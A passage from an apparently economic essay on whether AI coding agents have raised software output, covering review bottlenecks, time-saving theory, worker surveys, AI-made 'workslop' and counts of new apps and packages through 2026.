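| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Issues and epics finished | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

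Agents led to 23 per cent more pull requests but no detectable rise in finished issues and projects. The data are consistent with no gain in finished work or with a gain of 8 or 10 per cent, which would be worth a great deal to a software firm. They rule out a gain above 12 per cent, so finished work rose by at most about half as much as pull requests.

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of pull requests needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review was the bottleneck. Having more pull requests to read would make each one wait longer, but would not make it need more corrections. The additional revisions and comments suggest that the typical pull request also took more work to get right. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this, because AI can change the quality of code as well as raise its quantity, and both affect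 how much reviewers get through. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can reduce the checking that each pull request needs but cannot make a pull request worse.

Larger pull requests could explain some of the extra comments. In Jellyfish's earlier research, pull requests written with AI contained 18 per cent more code on average, and a longer change gives a reviewer more to comment on.

A count of finished issues could miss progress if teams used AI to take on harder ones. Chen and Stratton tested for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. If issues had become bigger or more complex, the average predicted time should have risen, but they found no sign that it had. This method would not detect teams finishing the same issues with more thorough tests or tidier code, which Jellyfish suggests may be happening. Jellyfish supplied the data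 and sells tools for measuring developers, so it has an interest in the subject, but its suggestion is plausible.

The bottleneck may also have been earlier in the process, because a team can finish only the issues that somebody has written down. Jellyfish lists gathering requirements and making design decisions among the steps that hold teams back. The records do show slower review, but the flat count of issues does not show that review was the only constraint, and it may not have been the tightest one in every firm.

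### Employment

A firm could use AI to produce the same amount of software with fewer workers, and its count of finished issues would then stay flat despite the productivity gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this by counting each firm's workers from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from active Jellyfish accounts. Neither number changed detectably after firms adopted agents. The estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment and more than 13.8 per cent in engineering employment.

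The second of those limits is loose. The data do not exclude the possibility that a firm cut its engineers by 10 per cent and still finished the same number of issues, which would raise output per engineer by 11 per cent. Flat employment also does not mean that AI had no effect on the demand for engineers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains that higher productivity on existing tasks reduces the labour a firm needs, while an expansion of its software production increases it, and the two effects can offset each other.

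Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports that after three years of AI use the number of software developer jobs had kept growing and reached a record. Firms in general do not seem to have used faster coding to shrink their teams.

### Why the two studies differ

Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 109 per cent, while Chen and Stratton found that agents raised them by 20 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the first study measured people who had chosen to use a tool, while the second measured everyone at a firm that had started using one, including engineers who never opened it and so lowered the average gain.

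The GitHub sample also covers different people from the firm studies. It contains many occasional contributors, who have the largest percentage gains and are weighted the same as everyone else. Professional engineers, who commit code all week, presumably resemble its most active members, and the most active tenth made only 12 per cent more commits and no more releases. Those figures are consistent with the ones from firms.

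The GitHub estimates may also be too high because the comparison group comes from a year earlier, so they include the effects of anything else that changed in that year, such as better chat assistants. The 23 per cent estimate for Docker, which used the same kind of comparison, gives some idea of the size of this bias. Chen and Stratton avoided the problem by comparing firms over the same months, but some of their comparison firms will have had engineers using AI on private accounts, which would make their estimates too small.

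The disagreement at the last stage is smaller than it looks. A 20 per cent rise in releases is above Chen and Stratton's 12 per cent limit, but subtracting Docker's gain reduces it to 8 per cent. The bottleneck formula gives a similar result. Starting from the firms' 23 per cent gain in pull requests, it implies gains of about 15 per cent at the next stage and 11 per cent at the last, just inside the limit. This is only a rough check, because issues and epics do not match repositories and releases exactly. Still, the firm data are compatible with the gain that Demirer and colleagues' model implies, and equally compatible with no gain.

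For the plateau claim, this means that the volume of finished software had stayed flat or risen modestly among people and firms that had adopted agents by the start of 2026. The evidence rules out a doubling by that date, except perhaps for newcomers, whom neither study covers well.

### What happens when agents do the reviewing

The review bottleneck may not last. Autocomplete sped up typing but left the rest of the work to people. Agents then took over commits and pull requests, which made review the limiting step. Agents can also review code, and if they do it well, the gains that Chen and Stratton found held up in the review queue should reach released software.

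*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Engineers could use commercial AI tools without limits on spending. The study used the firm's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

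The firm did not reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per person barely changed when the officer made the announcement. They rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. The officer and his colleagues compared each developer with their own past output and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They do not regard the exact figure as settled, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

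The new pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers did not simply split their work to reach the announced target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise. Most of the gain was in repositories created since 2022, with little in the firm's older ones. This fits METR's early result that AI slowed down experienced developers working on large, long-established projects.

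The firm doubled its output of pull requests without review holding it back, but the way it reviewed code changed considerably. By the end, the firm's own labels attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, and each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without comments. Review bots wrote about half of all comments, so the number of comments at a firm like this one is a poor measure of how much human attention its code receives.

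Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the bots may now catch what people used to catch. Alternatively, the firm may have stopped doing some checks that it will miss later. The numbers of changes undone and fixes made after merging stayed flat, which favours the first two explanations. But those counts only include faults that somebody noticed by April 2026, and code that is merely hard to maintain does not produce a fault.

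He and colleagues did not measure what customers received, so nobody can tell from their data whether the bottleneck disappeared or moved to the next stage. By the formula, if pull requests double and the last two stages stay as they were, releases rise by about 25 per cent. That is far more than unlimited code alone would bring, but only a quarter of the increase in pull requests. Getting the rest would require speeding up the work after the merge, which means testing the whole product, deciding that it is ready and releasing it to users.

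He and colleagues chose a firm where AI ought to work well, and they regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Figures from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code changes, suggest that the average team may fall well short of those results. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, CircleCI analysed 28 million of these automated runs across thousands of teams and found that their number had risen by 59 per cent. For the median team, however, the flow of changes through the main branch fell by 7 per cent. Because the total grew while the median fell, a minority of teams must account for the increase. The figures come from a vendor, are reported second-hand, and do not separate teams that use agents from teams that don't. They are consistent with a few firms having reorganised review around AI, as the firm He and colleagues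 studied did, while many others have more code waiting to be merged.

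## How the time saved is spent

Slow review explains why faster coding may not lead to many more releases, but not why so many people who use AI feel several times more productive. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Tom Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, offers an explanation in which they can be right about their speed. He gives the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours without it. This looks like two days' work in one, but he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews. The same goes for most of the other work that AI speeds up, such as fact checks and charts. He guesses that the real gain is much lower than a doubling.

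Applied to software, the argument is that AI has made some tasks very quick, and people now do many more of them. These are mostly tasks people had judged not worth the time when they took longer. The hours saved can therefore be very large while the extra value stays small, so the plateau claim could be roughly true even if every report of a large speedup were accurate.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

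Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) turned this argument into a model in *Formal Uplift*. A worker with a fixed number of hours chooses how many of each task to do to get the most value, which can mean profit, finished papers or any other goal. AI then cuts the hours that some tasks need, and the worker chooses again.

Let *t* be the hours a task takes without AI and *t*′ the hours it takes with AI. Let *x* be the number of times the worker did the task before AI and *x*′ the number afterwards. Adding up over all tasks,

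gain on old tasks = Σ *t x* / Σ *t*′ *x*

gain on new tasks = Σ *t x*′ / Σ *t*′ *x*′

Both formulas divide hours without AI by hours with AI. The gain on old tasks does this for the work people did before they had AI, and the gain on new tasks does it for the work they choose now. The gain in value is the worth of a day's work now divided by the worth of a day's work then. Cunningham and Whitfill show that

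gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.

The lower limit holds because the worker could carry on as before. If AI makes the old tasks 1.25 times as fast, the worker can do 1.25 times as many of each and produce 1.25 times the value. A worker who switches to a different mix must expect it to be worth at least that much. The upper limit follows from what the worker chose to do before AI. If the new tasks would take three times as long without AI, the worker could have done a third of each in a day, for a third of the value, but chose other work. A day's work before AI was therefore worth at least a third of a day's work now, so the value of a day's work has at most tripled. Both limits assume that doing twice as much of everything doubles its value.

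Economists know this result from measuring inflation, where prices take the place of hours. A Laspeyres index tracks the cost of the goods people bought before prices changed, and a Paasche index tracks the cost of the goods they bought afterwards. The true change in the cost of living lies between the two, for the same reasons. METR credits the inequality to the economist Konüs, who published it in 1924.

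### A worker with a dashboard

Suppose a worker does eight core tasks a day, each taking an hour, and would need eight hours to build a dashboard (a page of charts that updates itself). With AI, each core task takes 0.8 hours and a dashboard takes half an hour. The worker now does 8.75 core tasks in seven hours and spends the eighth building two dashboards, the most anyone has a use for.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
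|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 8 ÷ (8 × 0.8) | 1.25 |
| Gain on new tasks | (8.75 × 1 + 2 × 8) ÷ 8 | 3.09 |
| Gain in value, if a dashboard is worth one core task | (8.75 + 2) ÷ 8 | 1.34 |

This worker could truthfully tell a survey that the day's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but the employer is getting about a third more value. Building the dashboards was still a better use of the hour than doing more core tasks, since it raised value to 1.34 rather than 1.25. Moving time to tasks that AI has made quicker raises value as long as people choose those tasks for what they are worth.

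The gain in value depends heavily on how much a dashboard is worth. Building two dashboards takes an hour, in which the worker could have done 1.25 core tasks, so a sensible worker builds them only if each is worth at least 0.625 core tasks. If each is worth exactly that, the gain in value is 1.25. A dashboard worth more than eight core tasks would have been worth building before AI, and at exactly eight the gain in value is 3.09. The worker's choices show only that a dashboard is worth between 0.625 and eight core tasks.

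That range is narrow when AI's effect is modest and wide when it is large. In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests and needs both. If AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests, the gain is 33 per cent on old tasks and 50 per cent on new ones. If AI makes writing them five times as fast, the gains are 67 and 200 per cent, and on METR's assumptions the gain in value is 124 per cent.

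The change in developers' mix of tasks explains some of the gap between trials and surveys. METR thinks the tasks developers listed for its trials fall between the old mix and the new one. A survey that asks how long people's recent work would have taken without AI covers the new mix, so it should show larger gains than the trials even if everyone answers accurately.

### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham's draft compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota while other cars cost the same as before. METR has since used the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the hours saved suggest. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two writers began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, since earlier tools had not made it worth the effort. Each app would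 previously have taken months, but Cunningham and Whitfill consider the gain in value modest, because somebody who had built almost no personal software before cannot have valued it very highly.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because refusing to spend months on an app shows only that the app is worth less than months of other work, which is true of a lot of useful software. In the dashboard example, the same reasoning shows only that the dashboard is worth no more than eight core tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and might partly explain why people feel two to ten times more productive while national figures grow modestly, but they don't count these tasks.

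A related problem affects estimates that multiply time savings by the share of time people spend on a task. Cunningham calculated the effect of AI speeding up tasks fivefold when those tasks take up 10 per cent of someone's time. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between kinds of task, and on whether the 10 per cent is the share before or after AI arrived.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output if 10% is the share before AI | Gain in output if 10% is the share after AI |
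|---|---|---|
| 0 (no swapping) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (easy swapping) | 40.0% | 8.7% |

When tasks substitute easily for one another, people move time towards whatever has become faster. If they spend 10 per cent of their time on it afterwards, they spent only about 2 per cent before, so AI sped up very little of their original work. Cunningham thinks AI mostly speeds up tasks that substitute easily for others. For example, a quick dashboard can take the place of a memo. This is compatible with the low elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues estimated, because they measured it between stages of one product rather than between separate tasks.

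Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without help. The average estimated saving was 80 per cent, not counting any time people spent checking the results elsewhere. Anthropic estimates a total productivity gain of about 17 per cent, based on a fivefold speedup in the 11 per cent of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use Claude. METR considers this too high. Translating one paragraph may go five times as fast with Claude, but people bring Claude the paragraphs it handles well, and the rest of a translator's work may not speed up nearly as much.

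### When people do not choose tasks for their worth

The lower limit on value assumes that workers choose tasks by their value to whoever is measuring it. Suppose the worker with the dashboards has a manager who rewards visible output. The worker spends four hours a day building eight dashboards that nobody reads and the other four hours on five core tasks. That day's work would have taken 69 hours without AI, so the gain on new tasks is 8.6 times, but the work is worth only five-eighths of what the worker produced in a day before AI.

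In 2026, some large technology firms created roughly this kind of incentive by ranking staff on their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. A Meta employee built a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 workers, who used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably paid much less. Engineers there told him that people near the top produced throwaway work. A Microsoft engineer admitted to prototyping features that they never intended to build, and to asking an AI questions that the documentation answered ten times faster. At Salesforce, where a widget showed each engineer the minimum they were expected to spend, some asked AI for whole programs unrelated to their jobs.

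Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Cunningham and Whitfill's model counts only hours, so it leaves out the cost of tokens. If tokens double the cost of employing someone, the employer breaks even only when that person's work also doubles in value.

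These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous engineers at very large companies, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Tracking AI use can also help. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, thinks a leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to try the tools. Shopify built one in 2025, and its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were making, which would have exposed pointless use. The company later renamed it a usage dashboard so nobody would compete to top it.

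People can also misjudge value without any bad incentive. They choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about that. They may also knowingly spend hours on work that AI does badly, to learn the tool for later. METR notes that such factors could make the gain on new tasks smaller than the gain on old ones.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

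The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. The model predicts that speed will be higher than value, but METR had expected a larger gap, because a small amount of work can easily produce a big speed figure. If an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the whole week counts as 3.9 times as fast even if nothing else has changed.

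The reported gains in value are still large, but there are reasons to doubt them. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed replied. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Two value questions should have produced matching answers but did not, so many respondents were probably guessing. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the gap between perceived and measured speed made them more accurate, or too cautious.

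METR investigated the seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work produced with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. It was somewhat suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. It had too little information to judge the other two. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, though checking the most extreme answers gives little evidence about whether the typical answer is right.

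Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If AI doubled the value of their work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value their employees produce.

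### Where the saved hours go

Surveys of the wider workforce find much smaller savings. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations with a lot of work that chatbots can do, including software development. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they estimated the average saving at 3 per cent of working time, or about an hour of Denmark's standard 37-hour week.

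Eighty-five per cent of the chatbot users said they had put the time saved into other job tasks. About 30 per cent said they did more of the task they had saved time on, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The extra work may still have been valuable, since an employer can keep the gain without raising pay.

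The Danish survey also found that about 17 per cent of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, against 8 per cent elsewhere. Roughly 42 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35 per cent checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 per cent fitting AI into existing work. Much of this is overhead from using AI. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to how their students used it.

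A survey of 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea came to a different conclusion. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that AI cut users' working time by 3.8 per cent, but that workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). They conclude that people took most of the gain as leisure at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are the workers' own estimates and random error in either pulls the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users also said that their output had fallen. The two surveys may disagree about leisure partly because the Danish one asked people directly what they did with the time, and few people like to say they took a break, whereas the Korean one asked for hours worked excluding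 breaks.

In the experiment described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft and 66 large firms gave about half of 7,137 office workers, chosen at random, access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts AI inside email, documents and video meetings. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tracked all the workers' activity in those programs for six months instead of relying on self-reports. Workers who used Copilot in at least half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31 per cent, while replying to about as many conversations as before. Their time in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes rose by nearly four hours a week.

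What they did with those blocks is unclear. Time in meetings did not change, and the number of documents they finished did not rise significantly. The researchers could not see the content of anyone's work or time spent in other programs, so the hours may have gone to clients, thinking or idle time. About 0.8 hours a week of the reduction came from less email outside working hours, which benefits the worker but adds nothing to output. Dillon and colleagues think people changed the habits they could change alone, whereas shorter meetings need colleagues to agree. For the typical participant, only about 12 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot. The Danish and Korean surveys and the Microsoft experiment all cover chatbots and assistants from before coding agents became common, so they cannot show how developers spent the much larger savings they reported in 2026.

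### Work passed on to colleagues

People who save time with AI can create extra work for others. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-made documents, slides, emails or code that look finished but do not help the person who receives them. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. According to Fortune (2025), 40 per cent had received some in the past month, nearly half of it from colleagues at their own level, and each piece took just under two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at 186 dollars a month for each employee, or more than 9 million dollars a year for a company of 10,000.

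Collins (2025) points out in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the survey covered only bad AI-made work. It did not measure how much good AI-made work people had received, how much time they had saved by using AI themselves, or how much poor work colleagues had sent before AI. The people who send slop may always have sent poor work, and the AI version may be better.

BetterUp's figures support part of this objection. The annual total matches 186 dollars a month for the 41 per cent of employees who had received workslop, or about 76 dollars a month averaged over all employees. BetterUp also reports that each piece took the recipient an hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work properly. If the work needed doing anyway, the company lost those 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent on prompting, and the rest of the work moved from the sender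 to the recipient. Counting only the 20 minutes, which is 18 per cent of the reported time, would reduce the 9 million dollars to about 1.6 million. If nobody needed the document, the whole hour and 51 minutes was wasted.

The survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how much it costs. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reports that 53 per cent of respondents admitted at least sometimes sending colleagues AI-made work that was unhelpful, low-effort or poor. It attributes this to overwork and vague orders to use AI, which encourage people to use it for show. Workers also raise the complaint when researchers do not ask about slop by name. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19 per cent, described AI moving work to the recipient, who then had to verify claims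 or cut the text down. One objected to colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to check it.

As with the review queue in software teams, this moves work to someone else, which distorts the measures of gain. A sender who saves 90 minutes by forwarding an unchecked draft will report a large speedup, and neither formula subtracts the recipient's time.

### Value that no count records

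In a survey of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Examples included dashboards that were nice to have and exploratory work that would have been too expensive by hand. Since they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, roughly a sixth of everything they did was new. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so people who did no new work had to choose the same band, 0 to 20, as people for whom it was nearly a fifth.

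Sceptics can call the work in that 27 per cent Cadillac tasks, but developers can reply that it includes things they had always known they should do and never had time for. A test that catches a fault before release, or documentation that saves the next engineer an afternoon, adds nothing to the number of releases. A personal tool like Searls's earns no revenue and may have only one user. Exploratory work often leads nowhere, but it can stop a team from spending a month on the wrong design. METR agrees that AI can make valuable tasks possible and that measures of speed can miss this.

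Leisure is another use of the time saved. In the Korean survey, workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when Suh and Oh compared people whose output had changed by the same amount. Workers benefit from finishing the same work with less strain, although this benefit does not appear in their employers' output or in national accounts.

The weakness of this reply is that an unrecorded benefit can be used to explain away any disappointing result. But some of these benefits should eventually be measurable, since better tests ought to mean fewer faults, and researchers can test how much people value the rest. Cunningham suggests adding an artificial delay to each AI task, such as five minutes of filling in CAPTCHAs, and watching which tasks people drop. The dropped tasks were worth little more than the time they took with AI. METR would like to take AI away from some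 participants for a month, after asking their employers how much compensation they would want for the loss.

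## Counts of new software, 2021 to 2026

Judge's 2025 charts showed no rise in new software, but much of his data stopped that spring. Most counts that run into 2026 show a rise. The rise on Apple's App Store is far larger than the gain in releases that economists found among developers who adopted agents.

The App Store figures come mainly from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many apps appear and how often people download them. The Information published its numbers, as did TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, which took them from The New York Times. Demirer and colleagues compiled their own monthly counts for four marketplaces. Mariusz Gąsiewski, who leads Google's work on apps in central and eastern Europe, posted later figures for both phone app stores, which appear in Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder*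 (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counts packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to build on, and measures activity on GitHub. GitHub's *Octoverse* gives the company's own totals.

| Series | Earlier level | Low point | Latest figure | When the trend changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New iOS apps | 74,000 a month (2016) | 35,000 a month (2022) | 108,000 a month (April to June 2026) | During 2025, faster from December |
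| New Google Play apps | Over 120,000 a month (mid-2020) | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (spring 2026); 111,047 on another count (July 2026) | Early 2025 |
| New Chrome extensions | 5,000 a month (2023) | No fall | 13,000 a month (spring 2026) | 2024 |
| New SourceForge projects | Flat | No clear low | Flat (early 2026) | No change |
| New Python packages | +26% a year (before December 2022) | +1% a year (to January 2025) | +23% a year (since February 2025) | Early 2025 |
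| New Rust packages | +39% a year (before December 2022) | +19% a year (to January 2025) | +123% a year (since February 2025) | Early 2025 |
| Pull requests merged on GitHub | 35 million a month (year to August 2024) | No fall | 43.2 million a month (year to August 2025) | Early 2025 |
| New public GitHub repositories | Steady growth (2019 to 2024) | No fall | 67% more in the latest twelve months than in the twelve before | Early 2025 |

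### Apple's App Store

Developers published 890,000 new iOS apps in 2016, still the record for a full year, and about 420,000 in 2022, the lowest total since. The 2021 total was between the two. According to Sensor Tower, the yearly total was 48 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2016, then rose 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. It counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. Developers published almost 560,000 in the first half of 2026, about double the number in the first half of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total will be above one million, more than in 2021.

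Dividing each total by the months it covers shows when the rise happened.

| Period | New iOS apps a month |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 35,000 |
| 2024 | 38,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 47,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 53,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 79,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 108,000 |

The 2025 total was still a third below the 2016 record, so the 2025 figures alone could be read as a partial recovery. The monthly rate of new apps then doubled between the second half of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Seasonality doesn't explain the rise, which came after the rush of apps that Apple's new operating systems bring every autumn. Compared with the same quarters a year earlier, the count was up 84 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and roughly 110 per cent in the second.

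Other counts agree closely. Demirer and colleagues count between 30,000 and 50,000 new iOS apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 by April 2026. Gąsiewski counts 46,889 in March 2025 and 117,648 in July 2026. His figures may not be fully independent, because he could have used one of the commercial trackers, but Demirer and colleagues used their own snapshots of the store's catalogue.

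The increase is too large to have come only from established developers working faster. Interactive agents raised releases by somewhere between 8 and 20 per cent among developers who had released software before, while the monthly rate of new iOS apps in spring 2026 was 2.8 times the 2024 rate. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to vibe coding, in which people with little or no coding experience describe an app to a tool such as Replit or Bolt.new and publish what it builds. In MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, a writer whose site receives pitches from app developers reports that experienced developers are releasing more often and more people are releasing a first app, but neither source gives a count.

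Newcomers could in principle account for the entire rise in new apps. The spring 2026 rate exceeds the 2024 rate by about 70,000 apps a month, so this would take about 840,000 new publishers a year if each released one app. That number is plausible, since GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The tripling of new apps therefore answers Judge's question, but it does not show that any professional developer has become three times as productive.

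### Google Play

New Android apps in Google's store, by contrast, fell steadily from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000 by spring 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues. Gąsiewski's count is similar for March 2025, at 46,136, but reaches 111,047 in July 2026.

Data from a third tracker, the commercial firm Appfigures, help to decide between them. Appfigures found that app releases in the first quarter of 2026 were up 60 per cent on the year before, and AI Directory notes that this covers both stores. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 128,000 new iOS apps in the first quarter of 2025, and Google Play had about 44,000 a month, or 132,000 in the quarter, for a total of 260,000. A 60 per cent rise takes that to 416,000. Subtracting the 235,800 iOS apps leaves about 180,000 for Google Play, or 60,000 a month, the number that Demirer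 and colleagues report.

This calculation is only a rough check because it mixes three sources. If it is right, Google Play's monthly count would have had to almost double between the first quarter and July to reach Gąsiewski's figure. The App Store's rate rose by about half over the same months, so a near-doubling is possible but steep. Removals may explain part of the gap. Google takes down many more apps than the other stores do, which Demirer and colleagues say makes their series noisy. Their count may miss an app that is removed between two snapshots, while a count of submissions would include it.

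Google's filtering affects every one of these numbers. According to Android Authority's *Android security gets aggressive as Google bans thousands of developers* (2026), the company blocked more than 1.75 million harmful apps in 2025, or about 146,000 a month. That is roughly three times the number of new apps that reached the store. Had Google blocked 5 per cent fewer, about 7,000 more apps a month would have reached the store, raising the count by around 14 per cent with no change in what developers wrote. Some of the blocked apps were probably repeat attempts, but filtering would still affect the count. The long fall since 2020 may reflect stricter screening as much as declining interest in writing Android apps, and neither would show that AI tools had failed.

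Google Play is still the best support for the plateau claim on volume. If the decline from 2020 to 2025 was as steady as Demirer and colleagues describe, the store was adding around 100,000 new apps a month in 2021. By their count it was still far below that rate in spring 2026, and by Gąsiewski's it had only just returned to that rate by July.

### Browser extensions and SourceForge

The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser (small programs that add a feature to it) rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 a month by spring 2026. The rise began in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so agents cannot explain all of the growth. Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete and other early tools to have made a difference. This is plausible, since a chatbot can write a whole extension in one reply.

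SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, shows no acceleration. Demirer and colleagues think its developers use AI less. The site's count is also weak evidence about the total amount of software, because a newcomer who builds something with an agent in 2026 has little reason to publish it there.

### Packages for programmers

Package counts provide a check on app store counts, since most people who publish packages are programmers. Gallagher and Dimmendaal examined PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, for the research company Answer.AI in *So where are all the AI apps?* (March 2026). They found no visible change in the monthly number of new packages after ChatGPT's release, apart from a few spikes that they attributed to spam and malware.

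Because anyone can publish an empty package, they then looked at the 1,500 packages with the most downloads in December 2025. The median number of new versions per package each year rose from five to six in 2022 and was back at five in 2025. These packages receive the great majority of downloads, so the Python code that most people depend on was updated no more often in 2025 than before AI tools arrived.

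The exception was young packages about AI. Among sampled packages that first appeared after ChatGPT, the median reached 35 releases a year in 2023, seven times the rate of the oldest group. Young packages always get more updates than old ones, but the gap was much wider than before 2020. Gallagher and Dimmendaal used a language model to sort packages by topic and found that most of the difference came from AI-related ones, which reached about 55 releases a year in 2023. Young packages on other subjects had only slightly more releases than young packages had in earlier years.

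They suggest that people who build AI tools may be the best at using them, or that investment in AI may be paying for more developers and longer hours. They doubt that skill accounts for most of it, and the timing supports their doubt. The peak came in 2023, two years before Claude Code, when no coding tool on sale could have multiplied a team's output by five or ten.

The sample makes the comparison between old and new packages less reliable, because a package from 2018 had seven years to reach the top 1,500 of December 2025, while one from 2024 had a year or two. Only exceptionally popular and well-funded new projects get in that quickly, and their rapid releases may be typical of fast-growing projects in any period. The flat line for older packages is more reliable, but these are the kind of mature projects in which METR found that early 2025 tools slowed experienced contributors.

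Malo and colleagues re-examined PyPI with data up to autumn 2026. New Python packages grew by 26 per cent a year before ChatGPT, by only 1 per cent a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and by 23 per cent a year from February 2025. Gallagher and Dimmendaal's data could include less than a year of this recovery, and a rise of that size is hard to see in a monthly series that moves between 5,000 and 15,000. Their finding of no obvious rise was therefore reasonable at the time, but later growth has made it out of date.

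Three other registries changed much more. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend line to each series and allowed its slope to change in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and in February 2025, when Claude Code appeared in preview. To reduce spam, they counted only Python packages with a second release within 90 days, Rust packages with more than one version, and Ruby packages still in the registry.

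| Registry | Change in growth after ChatGPT | Change in growth after agents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | −15.5 | +17.9 | +2.4 |
| crates.io (Rust) | −19.3 | +119.6 | +100.3 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | +10.4 | +84.9 | +95.3 |
| Packagist (PHP) | −5.8 | +55.1 | +49.3 |

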